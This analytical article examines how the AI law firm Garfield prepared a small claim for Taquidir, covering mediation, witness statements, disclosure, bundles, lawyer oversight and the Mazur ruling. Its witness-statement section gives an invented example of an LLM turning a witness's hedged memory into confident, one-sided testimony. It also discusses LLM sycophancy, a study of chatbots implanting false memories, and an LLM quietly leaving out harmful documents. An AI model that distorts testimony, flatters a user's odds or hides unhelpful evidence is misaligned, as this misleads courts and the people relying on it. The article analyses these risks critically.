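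The claimant fills in the questionnaire before the parties exchange witness statements, so she has to predict which witnesses she will need. For an oral agreement, these could be people who were present when it was made, heard about it soon afterwards or saw the work. Garfield eventually produced four witness statements for Taquidir's side. Reports do not include the number of witnesses she had named on the form or whether Garfield suggested any of them.

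### Mediation

For most small money claims issued since 22 May 2024, the court automatically refers the parties to its free mediation service once the defendant files a defence. The telephone appointment lasts up to an hour. A mediator speaks to each side separately and passes offers between them, but does not decide who is right. The parties must take part but do not have to settle. A party who misses the appointment without a good reason risks a penalty, which can include losing the claim or defence.

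Taquidir's claim was probably subject to this scheme, because Garfield could not have issued it before spring 2025. None of the reports of the case mentions mediation. Legal Cheek and Foot Anstey describe failed attempts to settle, but these came before she used Garfield, so they cannot have been mediation under the scheme. Most likely, the mediation appointment took place, produced no agreement and did not seem worth mentioning in a press release. Alternatively, the claim may have been exempt.

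In mediation, a claimant has to decide what offer to accept, which depends on how likely she is to win. The founders have said little about advising on this. If someone in Taquidir's position had a 60% chance of winning £7,000 and a 40% chance of losing her claim and owing £1,500 on the counterclaim, she could expect £3,600 on average (0.6 × £7,000 − 0.4 × £1,500), before the costs of continuing the case. An offer of £4,500 would then be a good one, even though accepting it might feel like giving up £2,500 she had earned.

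The arithmetic is easy, but the 60% is hard to estimate because it depends on how credible the witnesses are, and an LLM that tends to agree with its user is likely to put it too high. The user also has to judge offers during a phone call, when she may not have time to consult the LLM. Garfield has not said whether the system prepares its users for mediation or whether anyone from the firm joins the call.

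### The judge's silence

Young told Legal Futures that the case shows Garfield can produce documents that the judge and the other side's lawyers scrutinise, and that "become part of the proceedings with no comment". He said he took that as "a true compliment".

The argument has some force, because the business's lawyers had a reason to look for faults and could have asked the court to strike out a claim that made no legal sense. The judge was also able to decide the case in Taquidir's favour on the papers she had. The papers must therefore have met a basic standard, which some self-drafted claims do not.

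Judges also criticise bad AI work when they see it. Slaughter and May contrast Garfield's win with two other cases from 2026. In *Cork v Smith* the law firm Pinsent Masons misled the High Court by relying on an AI system's search results, and in *Munir* an immigration tribunal dealt with incorrect citations in two cases and warned lawyers to check AI-produced work. But Garfield was barred from proposing case law, which made incorrect citations unlikely in its papers, so the lack of a reprimand shows little about how well it sets out facts.

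Mediocre papers could pass without comment for several ordinary reasons. Small claims judges are used to documents written by people without lawyers and make allowances for them. An opposing barrister gains little by complaining about the drafting, since the winner recovers few legal costs. If the particulars are vague, he may prefer to wait and ask the claimant about the gaps when she gives evidence.

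A judge's silence about the drafting is only weak evidence that the papers were good. Suppose, using invented numbers, that judges comment on the drafting in 5% of cases with good papers and 20% of cases with poor ones. They would then say nothing about it in 95% of cases with good papers and 80% of cases with poor ones. If someone initially thought the papers were equally likely to be good or poor, the judge's silence should raise their estimate of the chance that the papers were good from 50% to about 54%.

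The evidence for the silence itself also comes from Young. Li's opinion is better evidence, as he told reporters that the documents were "more than sufficient for the purposes of this trial". The most direct test would be to get a copy of the particulars from the court and check whether they include who said what to whom in the Kensington bar, and when.

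## The four witness statements

In most civil trials, a witness statement replaces the account the witness would otherwise give aloud. The witness confirms that the statement is hers, and the other side's barrister then questions her. The parties exchange statements beforehand, so each side knows roughly what the other's witnesses will say.

Garfield prepared four witness statements for Taquidir. The particulars of claim and the questionnaire put forward a party's case, so it is normal for someone else to write them. A witness statement should contain what one person remembers, which makes it the riskiest document for an LLM to draft.

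### The rules and the small claims exception

Part 32 of the Civil Procedure Rules and its practice direction set the general standard for witness statements. A statement must be in the witness's own words "if practicable". The witness must separate what she knows herself from what other people told her, and say who told her. She should describe how the statement was prepared, for example in a meeting or over the telephone.

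Part 22 requires a witness statement to end with a statement of truth, which opens "I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true". The witness then acknowledges that anyone who makes a false statement without honestly believing it may face proceedings for contempt of court. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. A witness who sincerely believes a false statement is not in contempt for signing it. A lawyer can sign a claim form for a client, but only the witness can sign this statement of truth.

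Much of this does not apply on the small claims track. Rule 27.2 excludes all of Part 32 except the judge's general power to control the evidence. Under rule 27.8, the strict rules of evidence do not apply, the judge need not hear witnesses on oath, and she may limit cross-examination. She can decide whether to order witness statements. Under the practice direction, she must consider, among other things, whether the parties have lawyers, how much money is at stake and what the dispute is about.

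Part 22 still applies under rule 27.2, so Taquidir's witnesses needed to sign statements of truth, but no rule strictly required Garfield to use their own words or explain how it had prepared the statements. In an article on AI and evidence that discusses Garfield, the law firm CMS likewise says that the format of small claims statements is "much less strict". The judge can still give very little weight to a statement that does not sound like the person who signed it.

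### Proving a conversation

English judges are wary of people's memories of conversations. In *Gestmin v Credit Suisse* (2013), Mr Justice Leggatt said that judges in commercial cases should base their findings mainly on documents and known facts, and rely little on recollection. He took the same approach in *Blue v Ashley* (2017), a case about a promise made in a pub. The Court of Appeal warned in *Kogan v Martin* (2019) that these remarks do not entitle judges to disregard witnesses.

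Small differences in wording matter a great deal in an oral agreement. Courts interpret the parties' words as a reasonable person would have understood them, whatever either party privately intended. "I'll see you right" is probably too vague to enforce, while "I'll pay you ten per cent" may be a contract.

Someone who was not in the bar can still be a useful witness, because the Court of Appeal held in *Maggs v Marsh* (2006) that what the parties said and did after making an oral contract can help show its terms.

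### Who the witnesses were

No source names the four witnesses or describes how Garfield took their accounts. Taquidir was almost certainly one of them. If each statement came from a different person, and all four gave evidence, then three of the seven reported witnesses testified for the business. Young's LinkedIn post, which Bar and Bench reproduce, mentions "numerous witnesses" and "extensive cross-examination" but gives no details.

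Legal Futures reports only that Taquidir used Garfield to "write four witness statements". It does not explain how the other witnesses' accounts reached the system, which they did not use themselves. Garfield may have sent them questions, or they may have written to Taquidir, who uploaded what they sent. She may instead have typed in what she expected each of them to say, in which case the statements would have presented one person's memory as several people's evidence. There is no sign that she did this, but the report does not rule it out.

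### One sentence, redrafted

LLMs tend to write complete, confident sentences, even though honest testimony is often incomplete and uncertain. When an LLM tidies up a recollection, it may drop an expression of doubt, choose a stronger verb or fill a gap with a detail from elsewhere in the file.

Return to the invented dispute in which Priya Alder says that Tom Rennie of Bistro Nine promised her ten per cent of a chef's first-year salary. Suppose that her friend Sam Okafor was in the hotel bar with them, and that he types this into the system:

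"I was there for some of it and I think Tom said he'd give her ten per cent or so if she found him a chef."

The LLM also has access to the claim record, and drafts this for him to sign:

"I was present when Mr Rennie agreed to pay Ms Alder ten per cent of the chef's first-year salary."

The new sentence is easier to read, and every change in it happens to help Alder:

| What Okafor typed | What the LLM wrote | Effect |
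|---|---|---|
| "there for some of it" | "present" | Hides the fact that he missed part of the conversation |
| "I think" | Nothing | Removes his doubt |
| "said he'd give her" | "agreed to pay" | Turns a remark into a contract |
| "ten per cent or so" | "ten per cent" | Makes the price exact |
| Nothing about salary | "of the chef's first-year salary" | Adds a term from the claim record |

At trial, Bistro Nine's barrister might begin by asking Okafor where he was sitting. He says he went to the bar twice to order drinks, so he did not hear everything. She asks what Rennie said, and he answers "ten per cent or so", much as he first typed it. She points out that his statement omits "or so". She asks what the ten per cent was of, and he supposes it was the salary. When she asks where he got "first-year salary", he says it was already in the draft when he received it. The particulars of claim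 contain nearly the same phrase, so she can suggest to the judge that one author wrote both Alder's case and her supporting witness's evidence.

None of these questions would have undermined Okafor's original sentence. It would also have helped Alder, because a second person remembered a promise of about ten per cent. After the cross-examination, the judge may doubt even the parts Okafor got right.

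The questions work only because Okafor still remembers his own version. If he reads the redraft several times before the trial, he may come to remember Rennie mentioning the first-year salary. In *Gestmin*, Leggatt described how this happens when a lawyer writes the statement. The witness rereads it, and her memory comes to depend more on the document than on the event. Cross-examination may then fail to reveal the mistake. The statement of truth doesn't help either, because Okafor would honestly believe what he was signing.

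There is some experimental evidence that an LLM can have this effect. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a robbery. An LLM chatbot then interviewed some of them, asking a few misleading questions and confirming wrong answers. Those it interviewed formed more than three times as many false memories as a control group that had no interview. The researchers designed the chatbot to mislead, so their result is weak evidence of how often an ordinary drafting tool would do the same. But it suggests that the questions an LLM asks a witness can matter as much as the sentences it writes for her.

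### Solicitors redraft too

Solicitors have long drafted statements for witnesses. They interview the witness, write up her account in orderly paragraphs and send it to her to check, and the result rarely sounds like anyone talking. *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report by the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, accepts that solicitors usually prepare witness statements and says that a lawyer who writes down a witness's words complies with the general rule.

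Human drafting can also taint a witness's evidence. Leggatt was complaining about statements that lawyers had drafted, and the courts have since tightened the rules for them. Practice Direction 57AC, which applies to trials in the Business and Property Courts, discourages leading questions and requires that a statement drafted by a lawyer not go beyond the record or notes of what the witness said.

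But a solicitor who interviews Okafor can hear him hesitate and ask "ten per cent of what?" without suggesting the answer. An LLM working from one typed sentence has much less information. It could ask the same question, but it might instead ask "was that ten per cent of the first-year salary?", and a witness who wants to help his friend would probably say yes. The solicitor also has a professional duty not to mislead the court, though that duty did not prevent the practices that Leggatt criticised.

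Garfield's other safeguard is the client's approval, but Taquidir was badly placed to check the other witnesses' statements. She might know that a friend's draft had the date wrong, but she could not know whether he really remembered the words in it, and she had a financial interest in his sounding certain. Young reviewed the firm's documents before they went out, but he had not been in the Kensington bar and could not check the friend's memory either. Only the witness can do that, and he needs to understand that he should put back any doubts the draft left out.

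Garfield may leave a fuller record of a witness's account than a solicitor would, because it receives the account as text and a solicitor's notes are usually less complete. If Garfield keeps that text, anyone with access could compare it line by line with the finished statement. Such drafts and communications are normally privileged, so a party can withhold them from the other side, but she can choose to disclose them if someone challenges the wording.

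### The missing drafts in *Godwin v Godwin*

The High Court dealt with this problem in *Godwin v Godwin* in April 2026, a few weeks before the Wandsworth hearing. Two brothers disagreed about where to bury their father. One brother and his former wife said in their witness statements that they had used a "digital assistant", which turned out to be ChatGPT, for grammar, spelling and presentation.

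Both said they had written first drafts themselves and that ChatGPT had not added, removed or rearranged any words, but they had not given the court those drafts. According to CMS, Judge Klein could not tell how they had used ChatGPT or whether the statements were in their own words, and he wondered whether ChatGPT had supplied the phrase "digital assistant". He treated the evidence cautiously, and Mishcon de Reya's *Godwin v Godwin* (2026) reports that he gave it less weight. Reed Smith's *(A)I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* also notes that it was difficult to test what the tool had changed.

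A criminal appeal later in the year shows that an earlier record can help. The only prosecution witness in a rape trial had used AI to prepare for cross-examination, and the witness's phone contained practice questions with suggested answers. The trial judge stopped the case. According to Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026), the Court of Appeal reversed the decision, partly because the witness had given a recorded police interview long before using AI and the jury could see the AI material. The court still said witnesses should be "firmly discouraged" from using AI to prepare their evidence.

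*Godwin* did not directly apply at Wandsworth because the court in that case had ordered the witnesses to follow Practice Direction 57AC, which does not cover ordinary small claims. The business's barrister could still have cited *Godwin* to argue that the judge should give Taquidir's statements little weight, but nobody has reported whether he did.

### What the Civil Justice Council proposed

The Civil Justice Council published its interim report on 17 February 2026 and consulted on it until April. For witness statements at trial, it proposed that a lawyer should declare that AI had not been used to generate the content. Generating content would include "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing the witness's evidence". Lawyers could still use AI for transcription and for correcting spelling or grammar.

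The council was much more relaxed about documents that argue a party's case. It thought particulars of claim needed no declaration if they named the lawyer taking professional responsibility for them. It gave Garfield as an example, describing it as a firm that produces "simple documents" such as particulars under a human lawyer's oversight. It did not mention that the firm also produces witness statements.

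The final report came out at the end of October with 15 recommendations. According to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026), the main change for witness statements is that the witness, rather than the lawyer, would declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the statement's "substantive content". The headline is slightly misleading, because a witness whose evidence was shaped by AI could not honestly make this declaration.

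The council said it was concerned with the result of using AI, not with the tool. Carolino (2026), in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, likewise notes that the declaration would not rule out any particular product. That leaves room for argument about rephrasing, as three possible versions of Okafor's evidence show:

| What the LLM does | February declaration by the lawyer | October declaration by Okafor |
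|---|---|---|
| Corrects his spelling | Allowed | Allowed |
| Writes "I think Mr Rennie offered her about ten per cent" | Not allowed, because it rephrases his evidence | Unclear |
| Writes "agreed to pay ten per cent of the chef's first-year salary" | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The second version keeps his doubt and the approximate figure, so its substance is arguably his. But the wording is not quite his, and the council said the declaration was meant to ensure that witnesses give evidence in their own words.

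### Would it have applied to Taquidir's case?

The declaration did not exist in May 2026, so her witnesses could not have broken the rule. It is still only a recommendation. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that the council wants the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which drafts the courts' rules, to put the council's approach into a new practice direction. There is no report that the committee has done so.

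It is unclear whether a new rule would cover small claims. Neither the interim report nor the published accounts of the final report mention them. In February the council proposed to put the declaration in Part 32 for most trials. Rule 27.2 excludes small claims from nearly all of that Part, so the change would not have covered them unless the committee also amended Part 27. If the committee instead attaches the declaration to the statement of truth in Part 22, it would probably cover small claims. The council also recommended urgent work on guidance for claimants without lawyers.

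If the October declaration had applied, Taquidir's witnesses could not have made it unless the system had recorded their accounts without changing the substance. Garfield has not said that it does this. If the system drafts witness statements as it drafts other documents, by extracting facts from a conversation and then composing text, at least some of the four statements would probably have failed this requirement. The firm could adapt by having an LLM ask open questions and copying each answer into the statement unchanged, including any doubts the witness expresses.

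Even that would rely on accurate transcription. Hilborne (2026) reports in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* that social workers' use of such tools is "impacting the integrity of written documents". The council's interim report had treated transcription as merely administrative.

### The arguments over a declaration

The Law Society, which represents solicitors, and the Bar Council, which represents barristers, both supported a declaration. CMS report that the Law Society wanted courts to go further in the meantime and issue guidance that AI should not be used to produce witness statements at all. The Bar Council argued that many AI tools suggest changes to the text, so a witness could end up with conclusions she would not have reached herself. Okafor's "agreed to pay" is an example.

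The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers opposed declarations about AI use in witness statements. In Legal Futures' *Declarations on AI in witness statements "would reduce efficiency"*, it warned of satellite litigation, in which the parties fight over how a document was prepared instead of the dispute itself. In a small claim, an extra hour of argument about chat logs could easily cost more than the disputed part of the debt, and a defendant with lawyers could use the threat of it against a claimant without them.

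Some respondents to the consultation doubted whether AI needed a special rule. The council acknowledged in July that many of the concerns overlapped with existing principles, and asked whether statements of truth, disclosure and cross-examination were enough. These safeguards are probably enough to catch a witness like Okafor if he still remembers what he first said, but they are much weaker if he has come to believe the redraft. A declaration would be most useful in that second case, if it required someone to keep the original.

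A declaration also needs a clear meaning. In Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements*, lawyers said that even routine preparation and research might count as "influencing" evidence. If a witness asks a chatbot when a bar closed in 2021 and then remembers leaving at closing time, it is hard to say whether AI influenced her statement, and a witness in a £7,000 claim should not need legal advice to decide.

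### The barrister's assessment

Li, who had to use the witness statements, said in a LinkedIn post quoted by The Independent that Garfield's statements of case, witness statements and bundle gave him "a solid foundation from which to prepare cross-examination and closing submissions". A barrister who joins a case shortly before trial needs to find out quickly what each of his witnesses can prove and where the other side disagrees, and Li was evidently able to do so.

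His praise covers all the papers together, so it is hard to know what he thought of the witness statements alone. He was also judging whether they were useful to an advocate, not whether they matched what the witnesses remembered. The redraft of Okafor's evidence would also look like a solid foundation until someone questioned him about it. Taquidir's witnesses faced such questioning and she won, so any redrafting did not lose her the case. Someone would have to compare the four statements with what the witnesses first told the system to find out whether there was any redrafting.

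## Disclosure and the trial bundle

A judge deciding whether two people made a deal in a bar will want to see what they wrote to each other afterwards. Bar and Bench credits Garfield with preparing "disclosure filings" in Taquidir's case, and Computer Weekly refers to "document production". Her barrister's chambers, One Essex Court, say the firm "dealt with disclosure". Young did not mention disclosure when he listed the system's work for Legal Futures. The year before, he told The Geek in Review that document production in small claims is "a very limited thing".

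### What a small claim requires

In larger claims, Part 31 of the Civil Procedure Rules normally requires each side to search for relevant documents and disclose those that damage its case as well as those that help it. A claimant who finds an email that ruins her claim has to reveal that it exists, and the other side can usually read it. The search alone can easily cost more than £7,000 in solicitors' time.

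The Ministry of Justice's *Part 27*, the rules for small claims, excludes Part 31. Instead, the court usually orders each party to send the court and the other side copies of all documents "on which he intends to rely" at least 14 days before the hearing. Neither party has to search for or hand over documents that harm its own case. If this order applied to the hearing on 14 May 2026, Taquidir's copies were due by 29 April, because the rules count neither the day of delivery nor the day of the hearing.

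The Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 27A* adds that the copies should include the letter making the claim and the reply, and that the parties must bring the original documents to the hearing. For a text message, the phone is the nearest thing to an original. If a party ignores these directions, the judge may adjourn the hearing and make that party pay costs.

The judge can also give special directions. For example, she can order one party to let the other inspect a document. She can also require signed statements from every witness and warn that she may disregard evidence from a party who does not comply. The business's solicitors could have asked for an order covering Taquidir's messages about her fees. Nobody has published the directions in this case, though the four witness statements suggest that the court ordered written evidence.

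The "disclosure filings" were therefore most likely copies of Taquidir's own documents, which Garfield sent to the court and the business's solicitors. They may have been the same papers as the trial bundle, in which case the press has counted one task twice.

### Making the bundle

A small claim does not strictly need a bundle, according to Advicenow, a legal information website for the public. People often make one anyway, because the hearing may last only an hour and nobody wants to spend it looking for an invoice. A bundle normally combines both sides' documents. The work runs roughly as follows:

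| Step | What it involves | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Find the messages, invoices and bank records | Needs a view of the issues, to know where to look |
| Choose | Pick the documents that bear on a disputed point | Needs a view of the issues |
| Serve | Send copies to the court and the other side on time | Mechanical |
| Agree the contents | Send the other side a draft index and add what it wants | Mechanical unless the sides disagree |
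| Put in order | Claim papers, court orders, witness statements, then other documents | Mostly mechanical |
| Number and index | Number every page and list where each document starts | Mechanical |

Advicenow recommends numbering the bundle's pages only after the other side has agreed the contents, because a late addition means either renumbering the pages or inserting extra ones as, say, 61a and 61b. In an electronic bundle, the page numbers in the index must match those of the PDF file. If someone adds an unnumbered cover sheet, a judge who types "38" into her PDF reader will see the page numbered 37.

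Ordinary software can reliably number and index uploaded documents, and several companies already sell this as a service. Alex Cook, senior partner at Helix Law, wrote after Taquidir's win that "old-school template documents and mail merges" can achieve much the same as Garfield. He is right about numbering and indexing, but a template cannot work out which of 300 messages proves a price.

When only one side has a solicitor, the court often tells that side to prepare the bundle. Here both sides had a law firm, and Garfield prepared it. If the bundle was joint, the business's solicitors probably checked the index, and they had a reason to object if one of their documents was missing. It is unclear whether they did, or how many bundles there were. One Essex Court mentions one trial bundle, while Bar and Bench and Computer Weekly refer to "bundles", which could mean separate sets from each side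 or several copies of one.

### Choosing the documents

In the invented dispute, Priya Alder and Bistro Nine disagree about whether Tom Rennie made her ten per cent fee conditional on the chef staying for three months. Suppose that Alder has these documents:

| Document | What it helps to show | Should Alder rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rennie's text to Alder, 9 May 2023: "Good to see you last night. 10% if you find me a chef" | There was a deal, at ten per cent | Yes |
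| Alder's email of 12 June introducing Ana Duarte | Alder did the work | Yes |
| Duarte's job offer, at £40,000 a year | The fee was £4,000 | Yes |
| Alder's invoice of 3 July, the day Duarte started | Alder thought payment was due that day | Yes |
| Rennie's text to Alder, 10 July: "Ana's brilliant. I'll sort you out Friday" | Rennie meant to pay long before three months had passed | Yes |
| Alder's text to her friend Sam Okafor, 9 August: "Ana's quit. Tom did say three months, so bang goes my fee" | Bistro Nine may be right | No, it harms her case |
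| Sixty messages about a staff handbook | Nothing in dispute | No |

Most of these choices are easy, but Alder could overlook Rennie's text of 10 July. It doesn't mention a fee, a percentage or an agreement, so a search for those words would miss it. The text was just a friendly message when Alder wrote her demand letter, but it became her best evidence once Bistro Nine raised the three-month condition.

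If Alder leaves that text out, the judge has little except her word against Rennie's on whether there was a condition. Alder has to prove the terms she relies on, so if the judge cannot decide whom to believe, she loses. If she includes the text, Rennie has to explain why he offered to pay in July what he says was not due until October.

An LLM with the defence and all the messages might well spot the text's importance, perhaps more reliably than a busy solicitor. But it would need even the messages that Alder thought too trivial to upload, and it would have to look through them again after the defence arrived. The practice direction would not prompt her to look for the text either, because its list of useful documents for contract disputes includes written contracts, invoices, estimates and photographs, but not messages.

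No source explains who chose the documents in Taquidir's case. She may have picked them herself and left the system to put them in order, which is clerical work. Or the system may have read her messages with the business and recommended some of them, which is much closer to a solicitor's work. When Young described the platform to Litigating AI, he mentioned users uploading invoices and contracts, but not messages.

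### A message that only the client has

Bistro Nine has its own copies of everything Rennie sent to Alder or received from her, so if Alder left out one of those messages because it hurt her case, Bistro Nine could produce it. Only Alder and Okafor have the text to Okafor. Alder would have to disclose it in a larger claim, but in a small claim she can normally keep it to herself unless the judge orders otherwise.

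The system cannot find such a message unless someone supplies it. As Young told the American Arbitration Association, "the facts come from the client". A human solicitor also depends on the client. Either the system or a solicitor could ask Alder, "Have you written to anyone else about the fee?", but Garfield has not said which questions the system asks about unhelpful documents.

The lighter rules on disclosure do not allow anyone to lie. If Alder remembers Rennie setting the condition in the bar and signs a statement saying he did not, she risks proceedings for contempt of court. Her text may have an innocent explanation. For example, Rennie may have first mentioned three months in late July, after the deal was done. Bistro Nine's barrister could still ask Okafor whether Alder had ever told him about a condition, and he would have to answer truthfully.

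Solicitors and barristers must not mislead the court or help a client to do so. If Alder never tells her lawyers about the text, they can properly present her case as she describes it. If she shows them the text and admits that Rennie set the condition, they cannot submit a statement denying the condition. They would have to ask her to correct her case and, if she refused, stop acting for her. They could not normally tell the court why, because they would still owe her a duty of confidentiality.

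They also could not knowingly use half of a conversation to give a false impression. If Rennie's text of 9 May had continued "but only if they last three months", and Alder had cropped the screenshot after "chef", the direction to send only the documents she relied on would not have excused sending the cropped version.

Software makes it harder to say what a law firm knows. If Alder uploaded a year of messages, an LLM might read them and leave the text to Okafor out of the bundle because it is unhelpful. Young's review might not catch this, because a missing document is much harder to spot in a finished bundle than a wrong page number. The firm would then hold the text without any lawyer having read it, and the rules of conduct do not spell out whether the firm "knows" what it contains.

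The system could reduce this risk by giving the reviewer a list of the documents it left out and why. The founders have not described such a feature. There is no sign that Taquidir withheld anything.

### The handover to the barrister

Garfield instructed Li "shortly before" the trial, according to several reports, though none gives a date. Legal Futures says this was after Taquidir decided not to represent herself. If the usual deadline applied, her documents had to be ready by 29 April, so the system may have finished most of the papers before Li saw them. It may also have prepared them for a client who was going to present her own case.

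Legal Cheek reports that Li considered the documents "more than sufficient for the purposes of this trial". Young said Li was "pleasantly surprised" by their quality.

A late handover is a good test of whether a bundle is usable, because a barrister new to the case must learn it largely from the papers. Alder's barrister would have to find Rennie's text of 10 July, see that it undermines the three-month condition, and direct everyone to the right page while Rennie is giving evidence. If the text were mixed in with sixty messages about a staff handbook, he might not find it in time. Li got through a three-hour hearing with seven witnesses, so Taquidir's bundle must have been reasonably easy to use.

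The handover is a much weaker test of whether the bundle was complete. Li could judge only the documents he had, and those may not show that a message is missing. He could also make up for weak papers by questioning Taquidir before the hearing and asking for anything that seemed to be missing, although the judge might have refused to consider a late document. His words "for the purposes of this trial" also imply a modest standard, since small claims hearings are informal.

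No report gives the size of the bundle. Advicenow's sample index, apparently for a road accident claim with four witnesses, runs to 63 pages. Taquidir's bundle may well have been longer because her case had seven witnesses, but she may also have had fewer supporting documents.

It is also unknown whether Taquidir, Young or Li had to correct the bundle. That would be better evidence of the system's performance than Li's praise, because Li would have received much the same file whether the system produced a perfect bundle at the first attempt or Young rebuilt a bad one.

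### The skeleton argument

Before a hearing, an advocate often gives the judge a skeleton argument, a short written outline of their case. The small claims rules do not require one. Young told The Geek in Review that the system generates "a little skeleton argument", but his list of what it produced for Taquidir does not include one, nor does the account from Li's chambers. An anonymous commenter on Legal Cheek's report said a human wrote the skeleton, but gave no source.

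There may not have been a skeleton argument. If there was, Li probably wrote it, because barristers normally write their own and have to answer the judge's questions about them. Li has said that Garfield's papers helped him prepare his closing submissions, which suggests he worked out the argument himself. Still, Garfield may have drafted an outline while Taquidir was planning to represent herself, and Li may have used parts of it.

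Since the system is not allowed to propose case law, Li or another lawyer almost certainly added any cases cited in the skeleton argument. Barristers usually put their names at the end of a skeleton argument, so a copy would probably show whether Li took responsibility for it, though perhaps not who wrote the first draft.

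## Which lawyer was responsible for the work

Several reports of Taquidir's win claimed that no lawyer took part until Li arrived. Robbie wrote that Garfield won "without a single lawyer overseeing the pre-trial work", while Legal Cheek used the vaguer word "handling". Owens (2026) went furthest, writing in *A British AI law firm just won a court case* that the firm prepared every document "without any human lawyer involvement". Australasian Lawyer repeated that phrase the next day to describe how Garfield works in general.

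None of these outlets attributes the claim to Garfield, but it is easy to see where it came from. In Legal IT Insider's *UK regulator gives green light to tech-only law firm Garfield.Law*, Young called the business "a regulated law firm that's not providing services through human lawyers". Providing a service and overseeing it are different jobs, though, and the claim could mean at least four things:

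| What "no lawyer" could mean | Is it true of Taquidir's case? |
|---|---|
| No lawyer drafted the documents | Probably, apart from any corrections |
| No lawyer checked each document | Probably not, but nobody has confirmed it |
| No lawyer monitored the system | No |
| No lawyer was answerable for the work | No |

### Young's roles

When the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield, it announced that named solicitors would be "responsible for all the system outputs and for anything that goes wrong". The SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* names only Young, as both head of legal practice and head of finance. As head of legal practice, he is the firm's compliance officer for legal practice (COLP) and must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the firm follows the rules.

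The register also shows that the firm could start work on 14 March 2025, when its licence took effect. The press reported the licence some weeks later. It covers the conduct of litigation, as well as probate and the administration of oaths, which a debt-recovery system has little need for.

The Law Gazette described the ban on proposing case law and the need for the client to approve each step as conditions, but the register mentions neither. It lists only general terms for firms of this type, so the two restrictions may be assurances that Garfield gave during its eight-month application. In that case, it is less clear what would happen if the firm wanted to drop one, though the SRA would presumably expect to be told first.

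The regulator said it had checked that Garfield had "supervision and monitoring processes", with closer oversight of claims in the launch phase. In an August 2025 interview with the American Arbitration Association, Young said the firm met the SRA quarterly. Long said in the same interview that the system constantly sent reports of possible problems to the team, including Young, who is a solicitor.

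Young also co-designed the system, served as the firm's chief executive and decided whether his own checks were good enough. Small law firms often combine such roles. But Garfield would make more money if Young spent less time on each document, and no one else at the firm is known to have been responsible for telling him if he was reading too quickly.

If a mistake by the system had made Taquidir lose her claim, she could have complained to the Legal Ombudsman or sued Garfield for negligence, as a client of any other law firm could. To prove negligence, she would have had to show that a competent firm would have avoided the mistake and that it deprived her of a real chance of winning. Garfield's liability would not depend on whether a human had read the faulty document. Every regulated firm must carry insurance against such claims, and the minimum cover for a company like Garfield is £3 million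 per claim. Someone who drafts their own claim with a general chatbot has no such protection.

### Did Young check her documents?

At the launch in May 2025, Young told Legal IT Insider that he was "checking everything before it goes out". He planned to move later to "a risk-based sampling approach", which means reading only some documents and concentrating on the riskier kinds. The Law Gazette said that reading everything would not be viable if the system took off.

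By October 2025 Young's plan seemed to have changed. In Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*, he said that a qualified solicitor "checks each document before it is sent". He was that solicitor, and said he would recruit more if the system produced more documents than he could read. He also planned to add automated checks to the human ones. He did not mention sampling, perhaps because a High Court ruling the month before had made supervision a sensitive subject.

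Taquidir's claim form probably went to the court in the second half of 2025, when Young was, by his own account, reading everything. Garfield issued its first claim forms in mid-2025, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers using AI law firm to recover their debts*, and small claims usually take most of a year to reach a hearing.

The witness statements and trial bundle came later, probably in spring 2026, and Young has not said publicly what he was checking by then. Wooff's July 2026 guide to AI law firms still describes him as reviewing what the system generates, but a general description of the firm is weak evidence about one case. The reports of the trial, including the Financial Times story that PYMNTS relays, do not mention any review, so it is unknown whether Garfield had moved to checking only a sample of its work before it finished her papers.

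The firm's workload suggests that it didn't need to. Young says that 70 to 80% of claims end after the first letters, so at most 180 of the firm's 600 or so claims went further, and probably no more than 30 were defended. If he spent ten minutes on each first letter, another 20 minutes on each claim that went further and another five hours on each defended one, the total would be 310 hours in about 65 weeks, or less than five hours a week.

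Sampling would probably have picked out her case anyway. Young told Legal Futures that defended claims took up most of his checking time, and hers had a counterclaim and four witness statements, so a good risk-based sample would have included it. Young therefore probably read at least some of her documents, but no public record shows how closely he read them or whether he changed anything.

If he rewrote a paragraph, then a lawyer drafted part of her case. He also contributed to the documents indirectly, by supplying the legal rules for the expert system and writing much of its early code.

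### What *Mazur* decided

Under the Legal Services Act 2007, only an authorised or exempt person may conduct litigation, which means issuing court proceedings, pursuing or defending them, and taking related formal steps. Anyone else who does so commits a crime. People who run their own cases are exempt.

While Taquidir's claim was probably under way, the courts twice ruled on what this means for unqualified staff. *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* began, like her case, as a dispute over unpaid fees. Foot Anstey's *The Mazur judgment* recounts that a law firm instructed a second firm to recover more than £50,000 from two former clients. Peter Middleton, the second firm's head of commercial litigation, drafted the claim form and instructed the barrister. The clients discovered that he had no practising certificate and argued that he had conducted litigation unlawfully.

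In September 2025 Mr Justice Sheldon held in the High Court that unauthorised staff could support a solicitor conducting litigation but could not conduct it themselves, even under supervision. The ruling alarmed the many firms that relied on such staff. It also raised a question about Garfield, because its software has no practising certificate either.

Young replied, according to Legal Futures, that the Act's restriction applies to persons and software is not a person, so Garfield's system could not be conducting litigation. This is a good answer to the charge that the software was breaking the law. But if the software was not conducting the claims, an authorised or exempt person had to be, and his argument does not identify that person. CMS warned that software acting as a "proxy" for unauthorised staff might do work reserved for solicitors. According to Legal Futures' *Law Society calls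 for urgent SRA advice on impact of Mazur*, the Law Society wanted the regulator to explain how the ruling applied to AI.

If Young was right, the High Court ruling had the odd result that a computer program could file a claim form but a legal executive with hundreds of cases behind her could not, even under supervision. Young said in Legal IT Insider's *Garfield Law shares "£7k in 5 minutes" debt recovery* that law firms had approached him about replacing unqualified staff with AI.

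The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in *Julia Mazur and another -v- Charles Russell Speechlys LLP, and others* (2026) on 31 March 2026, six weeks before the Wandsworth hearing. Sir Colin Birss gave the leading judgment, which was about human staff. In 2024, while deputy head of civil justice, he had pointed to Garfield as an example of technology "absolutely at the core" of improving access to justice.

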